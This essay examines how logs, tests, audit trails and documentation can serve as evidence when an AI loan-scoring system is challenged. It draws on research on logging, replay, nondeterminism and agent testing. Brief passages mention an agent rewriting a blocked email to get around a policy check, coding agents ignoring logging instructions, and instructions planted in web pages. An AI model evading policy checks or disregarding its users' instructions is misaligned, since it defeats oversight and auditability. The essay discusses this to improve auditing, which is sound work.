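# Engineering logs, tests and documentation as evidence for AI accountability

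## Accountability, evidence and explanation in software

Software teams keep records because they would struggle to build or repair software without them. Programs write logs while they run, engineers save test results, and someone usually documents what a system is for and who approved the latest change. But software now decides, or helps decide, who gets a loan or a job. When such a decision goes wrong, a court, a regulator or the person affected may want these records as evidence. They may want to know what the system did, who is responsible, or the reason for the decision. Engineering records serve some of these purposes much better than others.

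### Accountability as a relation

Much of the writing on algorithms borrows its definition of accountability from the political scientist Mark Bovens's 2007 article *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*. The definition is narrower than the word's common use, which is often loose praise for good management. It describes a relation between an actor and a forum, such as a court, a parliament, a superior or a journalist. The actor has to explain and justify what it did. The forum can ask questions and reach a judgement, and the actor may then face consequences, such as a fine or an order to pay damages.

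Bovens argues that the possibility of consequences is essential, because without it the actor is only volunteering information. He avoids the word "sanctions" because an ombudsman can get people redress despite often having no formal power to punish anyone. Publishing information is not enough to meet the definition either, since it does not ensure that any particular body will examine it. A lender could put all its technical documents on its website without being accountable to anyone.

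When a computer system harms someone, it is less obvious who the forum is. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022), which applies Bovens to machine learning, includes the injured person in the forum almost automatically, with the power to demand explanations. *A relationship and not a thing* (2022) keeps regulators as the forum and adds the affected public as a third party, with courts often arbitrating disputes over harm. The company owes answers directly to an injured person who belongs to the forum, while one outside it needs a regulator or a judge to get them.

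In an invented example that will recur, a lender uses an AI system to score loan applications. On 3 March, version 2.3 of the scoring model rejects application 4417. The applicant complains and asks why.

The lender is the actor in this case. The model is not, since a model cannot owe anyone a justification or pay a fine.

### What a software team keeps records for

A log is a time-stamped record of events that a system writes automatically while it runs. Developers choose which events to record, mostly with debugging in mind. *Automated File-Level Logging Generation for Machine Learning Applications using LLMs* (2025) summarises a study of two industrial projects at Microsoft, in which Fu and colleagues found that developers log unexpected situations, where the system would throw an error, and critical points in the program's execution. *An Empirical Study on Logging Evolution On Stack Overflow*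 (2026) cites earlier research in which effective logging shortened debugging and improved diagnosis.

Teams test software to find faults before users meet them. A test record holds the inputs, the expected and actual results, and the version of the software tested. Teams test small pieces in isolation, then the pieces together, then the whole system, and finally check with its users that it does what they need. After each change they also rerun old tests to see whether the change broke something that used to work. Engineers call this regression testing, and teams usually do it just before a release, so a failure can stop a bad version from going out.

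Version control stores the source code and a history of every change to it. If a new version has a problem, the team can restore an earlier one. Larger teams add a formal approval process. The IEEE Computer Society's *SWEBOK Guide V4.0*, a reference work on generally accepted software engineering practice, describes the "baseline", a formally approved version that is fixed at a point in time and that the team can change only through a set procedure. Someone proposes a change, engineers estimate what it would affect, and a board (on a small project, perhaps just the project leader) accepts, modifies, defers or rejects it.

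Documentation is what people write about a system's purpose, data, design, known limits, approvals and changes. It is mainly used to hand work over to people who were not there at the start. An engineer who inherits undocumented code can run it, step through it and learn what it does. The IEEE guide points out that the difficulty is working out what the code is *intended* to do. A defect is a gap between what the code does and what it is intended to do, so without knowing the intention, an engineer may be unable to tell a defect from a design decision.

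The IEEE's own engineering guide notes that a team can use its configuration records, which track versions and approved changes, as evidence that it complied with regulations. *Accountability Capture* (Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues, 2025) divides such material into records *from* a system, such as logs, which describe how it actually ran, and records *about* it, such as design documents and risk assessments, which describe how people commissioned, built and monitored it. The same record can help an engineer repair a fault and an outsider investigate it, but the 100 practitioners surveyed for the paper reported tensions between what their own organisations wanted from records and what outside bodies wanted.

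### Evidence and traceability

Evidence is information that gives a forum a reason to believe or doubt a particular claim. The link to a particular claim is easy to forget with a thick file of technical records. A log entry with "2.3" in the version field supports the claim that version 2.3 scored application 4417, but has no bearing on whether that version was any good.

Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025), in *Can AI be Auditable?*, define an audit as a systematic, independent and evidence-based evaluation, typically against standards fixed in advance. According to Azarang (2026), in *From Traceability to Justifiability*, auditing standards treat asking people as a weak method, which the auditor should combine with inspecting things or redoing the work, and they treat undocumented work as work that nobody did. Under this harsh convention, if a lender's engineers tested version 2.3 carefully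 but kept no record, an auditor would treat the version as untested.

Records are most useful when someone can link them together. Traceability is the ability to link an outcome to the software version, data, settings and people that produced it. *Outlining Traceability* (2021) extends the idea to how and why people created the system, so that a reader can connect how the system operates with the human decisions behind it.

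*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes a scenario in which a bank runs a chatbot that answers customers' questions about mortgages. One customer follows its advice and then learns from the bank's underwriters that the recommended product was unsuitable. To investigate, the bank needs to know which version of the model was live in that channel at the time, which instructions and generation settings were active, which customers the rollout covered, who approved it, and whether anyone had applied an emergency fix. Ojewale and colleagues observe that in many current deployments this information is scattered across experiment trackers, build logs, configuration files and email threads. The bank may therefore be unable to put together a coherent timeline even if all the information exists.

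The bank needs so many items because the source code of an AI system determines only part of its behaviour. According to Azarang, the rest depends on the model version, the instructions, the sources from which the system retrieves information, the tools it can call, the runtime configuration and the environment. Any of these can change while the code stays the same, so a record that omits them can look complete but be nearly useless. In one delivery pipeline that Azarang describes, a new version of an AI system had to pass an evaluation before it could be used. The field identifying the evaluated system was empty in all fourteen evidence records of the build, and the only remaining identifier was the same for two different releases. The records therefore could not be used to establish what the team had evaluated. The team fixed the cause, a wiring error, within the week, but none of the pipeline's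 own checks had caught it.

### Four questions that people run together

The applicant has asked "why?", and an investigation of application 4417 could set out to answer any of these:

1. What happened?
2. Who was responsible?
3. Did they take due care?
4. Why did the system produce this output?

Most of this list predates AI. The political scientist Olsen, quoted in *An Interactionist View of Accountability*, describes accountability as establishing facts, assigning causality and responsibility, and applying standards to conduct and to the reasons people give for it. A human decision-maker can often address all of these. With software, the answers rest on different records, and sometimes on no record at all.

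If the lender's log is sound, the events are the easiest thing to establish: which version ran, on which input, at what time, and with what result.

A name in a file is not enough to establish responsibility. In *Where Accountability Lives*, Farrag and Saber (2026) distinguish between who carried out an action, who had the authority to allow it, who had a duty to check it, and who bears the consequences. They examined 121 documents about AI coding agents, which write and submit changes to software, and about the platforms and contracts that govern them. An approval on such a platform records that someone with authority approved a change, but not what that person understood. None of the documentation they collected described a record that the person had made the check the contract required. One vendor documents a product that approves some changes itself, although the vendor's terms leave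 the user responsible for evaluating them.

Test results and review notes can establish what the lender did before release, but deciding whether it took due care also requires judging whether a careful lender would have done more. The law does not always require this judgment. Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues (2017) point out in *Accountability of AI Under the Law* that under strict liability a defendant who causes an injury is liable even if careful, and that a person hurt by a badly designed product in the United States can recover damages without anyone examining how the manufacturer arrived at the design.

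The lender might respond to the complaint by saying that version 2.3 had passed all its tests before release. That could be true, and it would be relevant to whether the lender took due care, but the applicant would still not know why the system refused application 4417.

### What counts as an explanation

Almost any clarifying information can pass for an explanation in ordinary speech. Doshi-Velez and colleagues compare a general account of how an AI system decides to an account of how gravity works or how to bake a cake: it sets out the rules without mentioning any particular falling object or cake. An explanation of a decision, in the stricter sense that they adopt, describes in terms a human can follow how the decision-maker got from these inputs to this conclusion. It should let an observer tell how far a given input influenced the result, which means answering at least one of the following:

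- What were the main factors in the decision?
- Would a change in a certain factor have changed the decision?
- Why did two similar cases come out differently, or two different cases the same?

Their example of the last of these is a bank, which may properly consider income when it decides on loans, and even treat it as decisive, but should not give it more weight for one applicant than for another in much the same position.

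When a programmer wrote the software's rules, the log may be almost enough to explain a decision. For example, a loan program might contain the rule "refuse if repayments would exceed 40 per cent of income". If the log records that this rule fired, anyone reading it can see why the loan was refused and what change would have led to a different result.

A learned model has no such line. Its developers choose a general formula *f* that turns an application *x* into a score and contains many adjustable numbers, the parameters *θ*. They then run a training program on past loans whose outcomes *y* they already know. The program looks for the parameters that make the total error over those loans as small as it can:

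θ* = argmin over θ of Σᵢ L(f(xᵢ; θ), yᵢ)

where *L* measures how far the score for past loan *i* was from what actually happened. The lender's policy for telling good risks from bad now sits in θ*, and no person wrote it. The source code only specifies how to do the arithmetic.

How much this matters depends on the formula. If *f* is a weighted sum of ten inputs, anyone can read the ten weights. If it has millions of interacting parameters, the effect of income on the score may depend on every other entry in the application, and no single parameter stands for "income too low". The lender could log every multiplication the model performed on 3 March and still have no reason that the applicant could use. Verma and colleagues count this opacity among the chief technical obstacles to auditing AI, and note that it grows with the model's complexity.

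Doshi-Velez and colleagues were more hopeful, arguing that AI systems can generally give the kind of explanation the law already requires of humans, though this sometimes takes considerable resources. One can often find out whether a factor mattered by changing it and running the model again, without understanding the model's parameters. For application 4417, this test would require the exact input and a working copy of version 2.3, so it depends on what the lender kept.

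### "Decent DevOps"

A different response is to focus less on the inside of the model and more on the conduct of the people who built it. The computer scientist Joanna Bryson expressed this view in a keynote on 2 October 2025, which the software news site InfoQ reported in May 2026 in *Accountability is the Goal for AI, with EU Regulations Supporting Transparency*. Bryson summed up the AI Act, the European Union's law on artificial intelligence, by saying that anyone building a system that could alter people's lives had "better do decent DevOps" and be able to show that they followed best practice.

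DevOps is short for "development and operations". In many companies, one department wrote software and another kept it running. The developers wanted to release new versions, the operators wanted stability, and each blamed the other when something broke. *A Survey of DevOps Concepts and Challenges* (Leite, Rocha and colleagues, 2019) traces the name to 2008 and defines DevOps as a collaborative effort within an organisation to automate the continuous delivery of new software versions while guaranteeing that they are correct and reliable. In practice, automated tools build and test each new version before it goes into use and monitor it while it runs, so the team gets many of its records with little extra work.

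Bryson argues that the law calls for evidence of this kind. She says that audits concern process, including whether the company followed best practice, what the tests were, and how it knew the product was ready for release. Nobody, in her view, is going to audit what each neuron in a neural network does. She treats transparency as a means to accountability. The abstract of the talk, GOTO Copenhagen's *AI, Corporate Responsibility, and Democratic Legitimacy*, also compares AI with human institutions, which are far more complex and function adequately even though no individual understands them in every detail.

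This argument has considerable merit. Courts and regulators routinely hold companies to account without knowing what went on in any employee's brain, and Verma and colleagues define auditability so that a system can have it even if no one can explain the system's outputs. But the audits Bryson describes mainly check for due care, whereas the applicant asked about one refusal. Bryson also mentions that organisations in the EU must tell people how fully algorithmic decisions about them are made, so she does not claim that good process is all the law requires. It is harder to say whether good process could replace an explanation. Her argument is tested later, once it is clear what each kind of record can prove.

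## Logs: reconstructing what a system did

When the applicant complains about application 4417, the lender's log is the natural place to start. Suppose that the lender's system works in two steps. A language model reads the applicant's payslips and bank statements and extracts figures such as monthly income. The scoring model then turns those figures into an estimated chance that the applicant will repay, and the software refuses the loan if the estimate is below a threshold. For application 4417 it writes this entry:

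| Field | Recorded value |
|---|---|
| Time | 3 March, 14:07:09 UTC |
| Correlation identifier | 4417 |
| Document reader | model version 7, prompt version 12 |
| Scoring model | version 2.3 |
| Input | hash of the application file, and the file's location in the archive |
| Extracted income | 2,150 a month |
| Output | score 0.61 |
| Threshold | 0.65 |
| Outcome | refused |
| Human action | none |

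The correlation identifier is a label that every part of the system attaches to its log entries about the same case, so that someone can collect them later. The prompt is the written instructions the language model receives. A hash is a short string that software computes from a file. The same file always gives the same hash, and a changed file almost certainly gives a different one.

An investigator can reconstruct the event from this entry. Just after 14:07 on 3 March, version 7 of the document reader, using version 12 of its instructions, put the applicant's income at 2,150 a month. Version 2.3 of the scoring model estimated a 61 per cent chance of repayment. The lender required 65 per cent, so the software refused the loan, and no employee took part. The entry does not show why the model's estimate was 61 per cent.

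Deleting the fields one at a time shows what each is for:

- Without the time, nobody can check which lending policy was in force, or whether the refusal came before or after an update.
- Without the correlation identifier, the lender cannot connect the entry to other entries about the same application, and perhaps not even to the applicant.
- Without the reader's model and prompt versions, an investigator cannot find out which instructions produced the income figure.
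- Without the scoring model's version, the lender may have an excellent test report on version 2.3 and no way to show that it concerns the software that refused this loan.
- Without the hash, the lender cannot show that the file now in the archive is the one the system scored. If it has the hash but has lost the file, it can check a copy that the applicant supplies, but it cannot recover the contents from the hash.
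- Without the extracted income, a misread payslip looks the same as a low score on correct figures.
- Without the score, nobody can tell a narrow miss from a hopeless application.
- Without the threshold, nobody can tell whether 0.61 should have led to a refusal at all.
- Without the outcome, the entry shows what the software should have done, which may differ from what it did.
- Without the human-action field, nobody can tell whether an employee reviewed the case. An explicit "none" is worth more than a blank, because a blank could also mean that a review took place and the software did not record it.

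Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) generalize this exercise in *Auditable Agents*. They consider rules that a machine can check against a record, such as a rule that a certain tool requires the user's prior approval. The check has three possible outcomes: the system complied, it broke the rule, or the record is insufficient to tell ("undecidable"). If any field needed for the check is missing from every entry that bears on the rule, the outcome is always undecidable, however many events the log contains. They admit that this is not a deep result, but it matters in practice. For example, a lender whose log has ten million entries but no threshold field cannot check any of its refusals against its own policy.

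### What engineers want from a log

Engineers want logs to help them debug, warn them when a service slows down, and use few resources to write and store. *Do AI Coding Agents Log Like Humans?* (Ouatiti, Sayagh and colleagues, 2026) describes the trade-off: too little logging leaves engineers unable to diagnose failures, while too much slows the system and makes useful entries hard to find. A team can choose a sensible amount of logging for debugging and still end up with poor evidence for accountability.

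An engineer would see no fault to investigate in the refusal, because nothing crashed and the response arrived on time. Developers give each log statement a level, such as "debug", "info", "warning" or "error", and a team can switch off the lower levels in a live system to save space. An ordinary refusal would probably be logged as "info". *Automated File-Level Logging Generation for Machine Learning Applications using LLMs* summarises earlier research which found that machine-learning applications use "info" and "warning" most, so a team that keeps only warnings and errors may lose a large part of the logging its developers wrote.

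Some teams also keep only a sample of their logs, perhaps one request in a hundred. That is enough to measure average response times, but it leaves a 99 per cent chance that application 4417 is missing. Log files are also rotated, which means the software starts a new file at a set size or age and eventually deletes the oldest. If it keeps thirty days of logs and the applicant complains in May, the entry no longer exists, unless the law required the lender to keep it longer.

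Overwritten settings can mislead investigators. The threshold may be stored in a configuration file that holds only the current value. Suppose the lender lowers it from 0.65 to 0.60 on 10 March. In May, an investigator who compares a logged score of 0.61 from before the change with the threshold in the file will wrongly conclude that the score should have passed, and will look for a malfunction that never happened. Log statements also change. The logging-generation paper cites research in which developers changed 20 to 45 per cent of them at least once during a project's life, so entries from March and June may have different fields.

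AI systems now write some of this logging code. Ouatiti and colleagues compared 4,550 code changes by AI coding agents with 3,276 by humans, across 81 open-source repositories. The agents changed logging less often than humans in 58.4 per cent of the repositories, but where both added log statements, the agents added about 30 per cent more per thousand lines of code. Developers rarely gave explicit instructions about logging, and when they did, the agents failed to comply 67 per cent of the time. Humans made 72.5 per cent of the later repairs to logging, mostly without comment in the code review. Ouatiti and colleagues suggest that automatic checks may work better than written instructions. The lender could, for example, use a test that blocks any release whose decision entries lack a threshold.

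### How machine-learning projects log

*Studying Logging Practice in Machine Learning-based Applications* (2023), which describes itself as the first study of its subject, examined 110 open-source projects. It found that logging was common, but less so than in applications written in Java, C# or C/C++. Developers relied more on general-purpose logging libraries than on specialised tools for recording training runs.

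*Logging Requirement for Continuous Auditing of Responsible Machine Learning-based Applications* (Foalem, Da Silva and colleagues, 2025) classified a sample of 340 log statements from 85 projects that showed some concern with privacy, fairness, explainability or security. Of these statements, 73.2 per cent recorded no metric and mostly served general debugging. Another 14.1 per cent recorded training settings, 5 per cent recorded performance and 4.4 per cent recorded the model's learned parameters. Twelve practitioners answered a question about whether their logging supported responsible AI principles, and one said it did so "in no way, because the top-down commitment is missing."

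The result is more striking because these projects had been selected for their interest in responsible AI. But a log statement without a metric may still be useful evidence. The entry for application 4417, for example, would not need a fairness score to establish which version ran. The study also counted statements in open-source code, and a bank's live system may well log more, so the study is better evidence about developers' habits than about what a regulator would find at a lender. *Empirical Characterization of Logging Smells in Machine Learning Code* (Foalem, Da Silva and colleagues, 2026) sets out the protocol for a larger study by the same group, which will look for recurring bad practices in 86,143 log statements from 444 repositories. That study has no results yet.

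### Enough for debugging, too little for a refusal letter

*Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu, 2026) provides more direct evidence from a consumer credit product in the United States. The product used a group of AI agents, models that carry out a task by calling software tools over many steps, to check applicants' identities and recommend whether to pass, refer or reject them. American lenders that refuse credit must send an adverse-action notice with the principal reasons. According to the paper, most agent frameworks produce logs adequate for debugging, but in this deployment none produced a record of an individual decision that could support such a notice until the team built extra software to reconstruct it.

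Much of the trouble came from one missing field. The logs recorded the agents' tool calls but not the case identifier that the institution used for the applicant, so an auditor who started from a case could not reliably find the document retrievals and policy checks behind its outcome. The team then required the identifier in every tool call, so it had to change and retest every existing tool. After that, internal auditors could reconstruct the whole chain of calls from the identifier alone.

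A traceable decision can still rest on the wrong policy. The compliance team had dropped an extra identity check for applicants above a certain credit score, but the new policy document was still awaiting sign-off, so the agents kept retrieving the old one and applying the check. Internal auditors found the problem, which the system's own monitoring had not detected. Guda and colleagues therefore distinguish between whether a decision can be reconstructed and whether it was correct.

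This finding comes from one deployment described by consultants, and the underlying records are confidential, so outsiders cannot check it or tell how far it applies elsewhere. The process the agents replaced was also poorly documented. Human reviewers had worked across several systems and written unstructured notes, from which the institution could reconstruct the reasons in only some cases.

Agents need more logging than a single scoring model does because one decision is spread over many steps. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents*, reviewed 90 studies and compared logging methods by whether they capture, among other things, the inputs and results of each operation, messages between agents, and the permissions that applied. They conclude that even detailed logs may not provide sufficient evidence. In an example from Nian and colleagues, an agent tries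 to send an email, a policy check blocks it, the agent rewrites the text, and a person approves the second attempt. If the log contains only a database query and the final email, an auditor cannot tell whether the agent was never blocked or was trying to get around the policy.

### A record of the system's whole life

The idea of a recorder for investigators is older than these systems. In 2017 the roboticist Alan Winfield and the computer scientist Marina Jirotka argued in *The Case for an Ethical Black Box* that robots and autonomous systems should carry the equivalent of an aircraft's flight data recorder, so investigators could find out how and why an accident happened.

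The audit trail that Ojewale and colleagues proposed in January 2026 covers a system's development as well as its operation. It records the choice of a base model, the data, the training, the evaluation, the release and every later change. Each entry has the same core fields: an identifier, a time, the system, the actor, the type of event, and identifiers for the model, dataset and deployment. Further fields link each entry to the previous one so that later tampering is detectable.

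Software writes many of the entries in an audit trail, for instance when training starts or when someone changes the settings of a live model. People write others, for instance when a manager approves a release, waives a control or attests that an evaluation was complete. These entries record the person responsible, the stated reason, the scope and any conditions. A sector could add its own rules to the common format, such as requiring an approval entry before any deployment.

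In the proposal's mortgage-chatbot scenario, the bank's investigators could search such a trail for all events involving the chatbot around the date of the complaint. They would find the training data and test results at sign-off, which customers had access, the prompt and generation settings in effect, and who had authorised each expansion. The bank would still have to analyse its logs and interview staff to learn why this customer got bad advice. According to the proposal, a trail gives the order of events and the links between them but does not show that one caused another.

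The lender could use such a trail to find out when the threshold became 0.65 and who approved it, but it would still need the detailed decision log. To protect privacy and limit volume, the trail can hold only hashes and redacted summaries of individual requests, with pointers to fuller logs under stricter access controls. Ojewale and colleagues built a small open-source library to show that the approach needs few changes to existing software. But the bank in their example is hypothetical, and they leave the question of how auditors and regulators use these records to later research.

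### Replay

Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Observability in Finance*, list ten kinds of record that help a reviewer reconstruct a decision by an AI trading agent, including time-stamped inputs, the model version, human interventions, and outside records such as broker statements. None of the studies they reviewed recorded everything needed for a single decision. The most commonly recorded item was the agent's own reasoning and stated confidence, which they regard as a claim to test. The least common was a replay on identical inputs.

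Replay means running the archived system again on the recorded input to see whether it produces the same output. If version 2.3 gives 0.61 again, reviewers have more reason to trust the log entry. They can also use replay to test whether one factor mattered. In a fictional case that Ren and colleagues describe, a trading agent buys shares after reading a doctored headline, and the reviewers rerun the decision with and without the headline.

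Replay requires rebuilding the old system. If the lender rents its document reader from another company, that company may retire the model, and the lender could no longer run it. Vendors also update the models they host, so a firm may not be using the configuration it validated. If the system looks up documents, the collection may also have changed since March. After the episode with the outdated policy, Guda and colleagues' team recorded the identifier, version hash and retrieval time of every policy document an agent used. For a replay, the lender would also have to keep the old text.

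The same model can give different answers to the same text. A language model calculates a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word), and the software then picks one. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature zero the software always picks the most probable token, which should produce the same answer every time.

Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) reports an experiment in which this expectation failed. The company gave the model Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, where the text gives Feynman's birthplace, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City".

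The underlying cause is rounding. Computers store these numbers with limited precision, so the order of additions affects the result:

(0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ = 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) = 0.1

In the left-hand sum, the 0.1 disappears when the computer adds it to a much larger number. Thinking Machines Lab traced varying output to batching. A more common explanation is that graphics processors do many calculations at once and finish them in an unpredictable order, but when the lab repeated the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times on such a processor, the results were identical to the last bit. In batching, a server handles several users' requests together, and the size of the batch can change the order in which the software adds numbers for each request. When two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny difference can change which one ranks higher, and everything after it may then differ.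 The income figure for application 4417 could therefore, in principle, depend on how busy the server was at 14:07, which the log entry does not record.

The company solved this by rewriting the relevant routines so that batch size no longer affects the order of additions, and all 1,000 answers were then identical. The new routines were slower, however, and in a separate test with a smaller model, a job that normally took 26 seconds took 42. Later that month, LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) described a similar mode for SGLang, a program for running language models. That mode's average slowdown was 34.35 per cent, against 61.5 per cent in the company's test. It also lets users fix the random choices for each request, which makes output repeatable at temperatures above zero.

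The fix has to be in place when the decision is made, because switching it on in May cannot recover the conditions of 3 March. A different processor or software version can also change the numbers, so the log should identify both. Without these precautions, a single replay can neither confirm nor disprove the income figure in the log, but the lender can run the document reader many times and report how often each figure appears. Part of the investigation can also avoid the language model. An investigator can compare the extracted income in the log entry with the payslip and, if the lender has kept the other extracted figures too, rerun the scoring model separately.

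### When a log can answer a legal question

A legal dispute may depend on a fact that replay cannot reveal. In a July technical report, *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*, Janssen (2026) proposes a criterion for whether a log can answer a yes-or-no question about specific events and how they relate. The log must contain both the legal category of the events and the relation on which the answer depends, such as where information came from or whether an authorisation was still valid. More formally, a record *E* answers a question *D* if there is a procedure *f* for which *f(E)* gives the correct answer in every case the question covers. No such procedure exists if two situations would leave the same record but require different answers.

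Janssen gives the example of an information barrier, which a financial firm uses to keep confidential knowledge about deals away from its traders. Agent A has permission to read files in a deal room, which contain unpublished facts that could move a share price. Agent B has permission to send messages to the trading desk. The log shows that A read a file and that B later sent a message, and marks both actions as permitted. These entries would be the same whether B's message summarised the deal file or was about a meeting room, so they cannot show whether the barrier held, even if nobody has tampered with them.

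If the log also includes legal categories, marking the file as confidential and the desk as a place where confidential information must not go, it gives grounds for suspicion, but B's message could still have been about the meeting room. If the log instead records only that the message was derived from the file, it shows that information flowed, but not that the information was confidential. With both additions, an investigator can determine whether confidential information reached the desk, as long as it travelled through channels that the system records. The log would miss a case where an employee read the file on one screen and typed its contents into another.

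The same criterion applies if someone asks whether an employee could have stopped the refusal of application 4417. The entry "Human action: none" shows only that nobody did. To answer the question, the record would also need to identify who had the authority to override the system and how much time they had to use it.

One fair objection is that the criterion is nearly true by definition, since a record cannot settle a question that depends on facts missing from it. Janssen concedes that it may be trivial if the logs in use already contain both elements, and presents it only as a necessary condition, since a log could satisfy it and still be incomplete or false. The criterion also covers only what a record can establish on its own. A judge can combine a log that has few details with emails and testimony, and infer that the message probably came from the file. The criterion is probably most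 useful for designing logs, because it helps a firm work out, before a dispute begins, which fields it will need.

Janssen plans to test the criterion by having three panels of experts judge the same cases. One panel would get a plain log of actions, the second would get the log with information about where data came from, and the third would get a record with both the relations and the legal categories. If the panel with the plain log did as well on questions about relations as the panel with the full record, the criterion would be false or trivial for that setting. The report contains the protocol but no results, so it is still unknown how often an experienced investigator would fail because of the missing fields.

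The criterion also excludes explainability, along with fairness, robustness and transparency, because Janssen treats these as evaluations or as statistical properties of many decisions. The lender's log entry can show whether version 2.3 refused application 4417 without human review, because that is a fact about particular events. The applicant wants to know why the score was 0.61, which the criterion does not cover, so a log could meet it in full without giving the applicant a reason.

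## Tests: what a passed test shows

How much it is worth to the lender that version 2.3 passed all its tests depends on the tests, because engineers use the word for several activities:

- A unit test checks one small piece of code on its own. For example, it gives the function that makes the final decision a score of 0.61 and a threshold of 0.65, and checks that the function returns "refused".
- A regression test is an old test that the team reruns after a change.
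- An acceptance test checks whether the finished system does what its users need. The lender's credit department might work through fifty realistic applications before agreeing to use it.
- A statistical test runs the system on many cases and counts the errors. The team might run the document reader on 3,000 payslips and compare its income figures with those that employees found.

The first three usually give a pass or a fail, while a statistical test gives a rate, and someone has to decide which rate is good enough.

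The meaning of a passed test also depends on what the team compared the system with. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) distinguishes verification from validation in its *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing* (2025). Verification checks whether a system meets its specification, while validation checks whether it meets the needs of a particular use, which requires knowing the user and the setting. The company that sells the document reader can verify that it extracts figures as accurately as promised, but only someone who knows the lender's applicants and their payslips can validate it for this job.

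### Knowing the right answer

To run a test, a team needs a way to know the right answer, which engineers call a test oracle. For the threshold function, the oracle is simple arithmetic. For the document reader, it can be an employee who reads the same payslip, which is slow but works.

The scoring model has no such oracle for a single application. It gave application 4417 a 61 per cent chance of repayment, and either repayment or default would have been consistent with that estimate if the loan had been made. The team can only check the estimates for groups of borrowers. Among past borrowers whom the model scores at about 0.61, about 61 per cent should have repaid. This check is also limited, because a lender seldom finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid. Its test data therefore come mostly from people whom an earlier policy accepted, and are least informative about applicants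 like the one now complaining.

When a language model writes free text, a question may have many acceptable answers, and nobody can list them all beforehand. A common solution is to have another language model grade the answers. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) describes automatic grading, often by a language model, as increasingly central to how organisations measure AI, because it is consistent and works at scale. But the grader only approximates an oracle, and its mistakes become mistakes in the test result.

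Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) built *CatchBench*, a benchmark for methods that look for faults in AI agents. For part of the data, they counted something as a fault only if two language models agreed that it was one. Either model would then have found every fault in that part of the data because it had helped to define them, so they scored a third model instead. But they warn that even models from different companies may share the same preferences.

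Metamorphic testing partly avoids the need for an oracle. The tester changes the input in a way that should not matter and checks that the output stays the same. For application 4417, the tester could reorder the payslips, rename the file or change the applicant's name. If the extracted income changes from 2,150 to 2,510 when two pages are swapped, the tester knows that at least one of the figures is wrong without reading either page. Other changes should affect the output, but only in one direction. For example, a higher income with everything else equal should not lower the score.

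Someone has to decide which changes to the input should not affect the output, and that can be a question about lending more than about software. For instance, people may disagree about whether the applicant's postcode should affect the score. Metamorphic tests also miss any error that affects both versions of the input equally. For example, a model that refuses every applicant passes all the tests in which the output should stay the same. A language model can give different answers to identical text, so the tester first has to run the unchanged input several times to see how much the output varies.

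### How thoroughly teams test

A report that all tests passed means little if the tests exercised only a small part of the software. Two common measures of how thoroughly tests exercise software are coverage and the mutation score. Coverage is the share of the code that runs during the tests. The mutation score is the share of deliberately planted faults that make at least one test fail. A tool plants these small faults in the code, such as a "less than" in place of a "greater than", and reruns the tests.

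Xiong, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests*, measured test coverage and fault detection in ten popular open-source agent systems. They concentrated on the harness, the software that runs an agent and passes on its tool calls, and especially on the parts that depend on the model's output. On average, the developers' own tests ran 44 per cent of the lines in those parts and caught 34 per cent of the planted faults. In RD-Agent, the tests ran about 5 per cent of these lines and caught about 4 per cent of the faults, while in Kimi Code they ran 93 per cent and caught 71 per cent. The gap between Kimi Code's two figures shows that coverage alone can overstate how well code is tested, since a test can run a line without checking that it did the right thing. When Xiong and colleagues used a tool to write additional tests for these systems, it found 122 faults, 88 of them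 previously unknown.

Dai, Openja and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps*, looked at more projects in less depth. Of the 157 open-source agent projects they studied, 87.3 per cent had conventional software tests and 49.7 per cent had some form of evaluation, benchmark or adversarial test. Only eight projects, or 5.1 per cent, had tests with hostile inputs, such as instructions planted in a web page to redirect the agent. The study did not assess whether such tests worked.

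Similar gaps existed before agents became common. *An empirical study of testing machine learning in the wild* (2023) examined 11 open-source projects and found tests for 17 properties, but developers frequently tested only 20 to 30 per cent of them, including correctness, consistency and efficiency. The survey *Machine Learning Testing* (2019) also lists robustness, fairness, privacy and interpretability among the properties a team might test. A lender could therefore have excellent test results for correctness without ever having tested for fairness.

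These figures all come from open-source projects, and a supervised bank may well test more. But they are a good reason to ask what the lender's tests covered before giving much weight to the fact that it passed them.

### Care, knowledge and behaviour

A test record can be evidence that the lender took care, that it knew of a fault, or that its system generally behaves in a certain way. Each claim depends on different information in the record, and the same record may help the lender on one claim but hurt it on another.

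Whether the lender took care depends on what it did. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) divides compliance checks into controls and tests. Controls, such as documentation and governance procedures, establish accountability and traceability, while tests provide empirical evidence about the system. A dated test record has some value as both, because its results are evidence about the software and its existence is evidence that someone tested the software before release. A failed test followed by a repair and a second test may even be better evidence of care than a report with no failures, because it shows that the team acted on what it found.

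Care is harder to judge because there is no agreed list of tests that every careful developer runs. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), a draft published for comment in August, sets out a four-stage method for an organisation to design its own assessment, rather than a list of tests. (TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation.) The compliance adviser Larry Marks describes the stages in *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist* (2026). An organisation states its objectives, decides what to measure and how, carries out the measurements, and then interprets and questions the results. According to Marks, NIST thinks that AI systems and their uses vary too much for any single set of tests.

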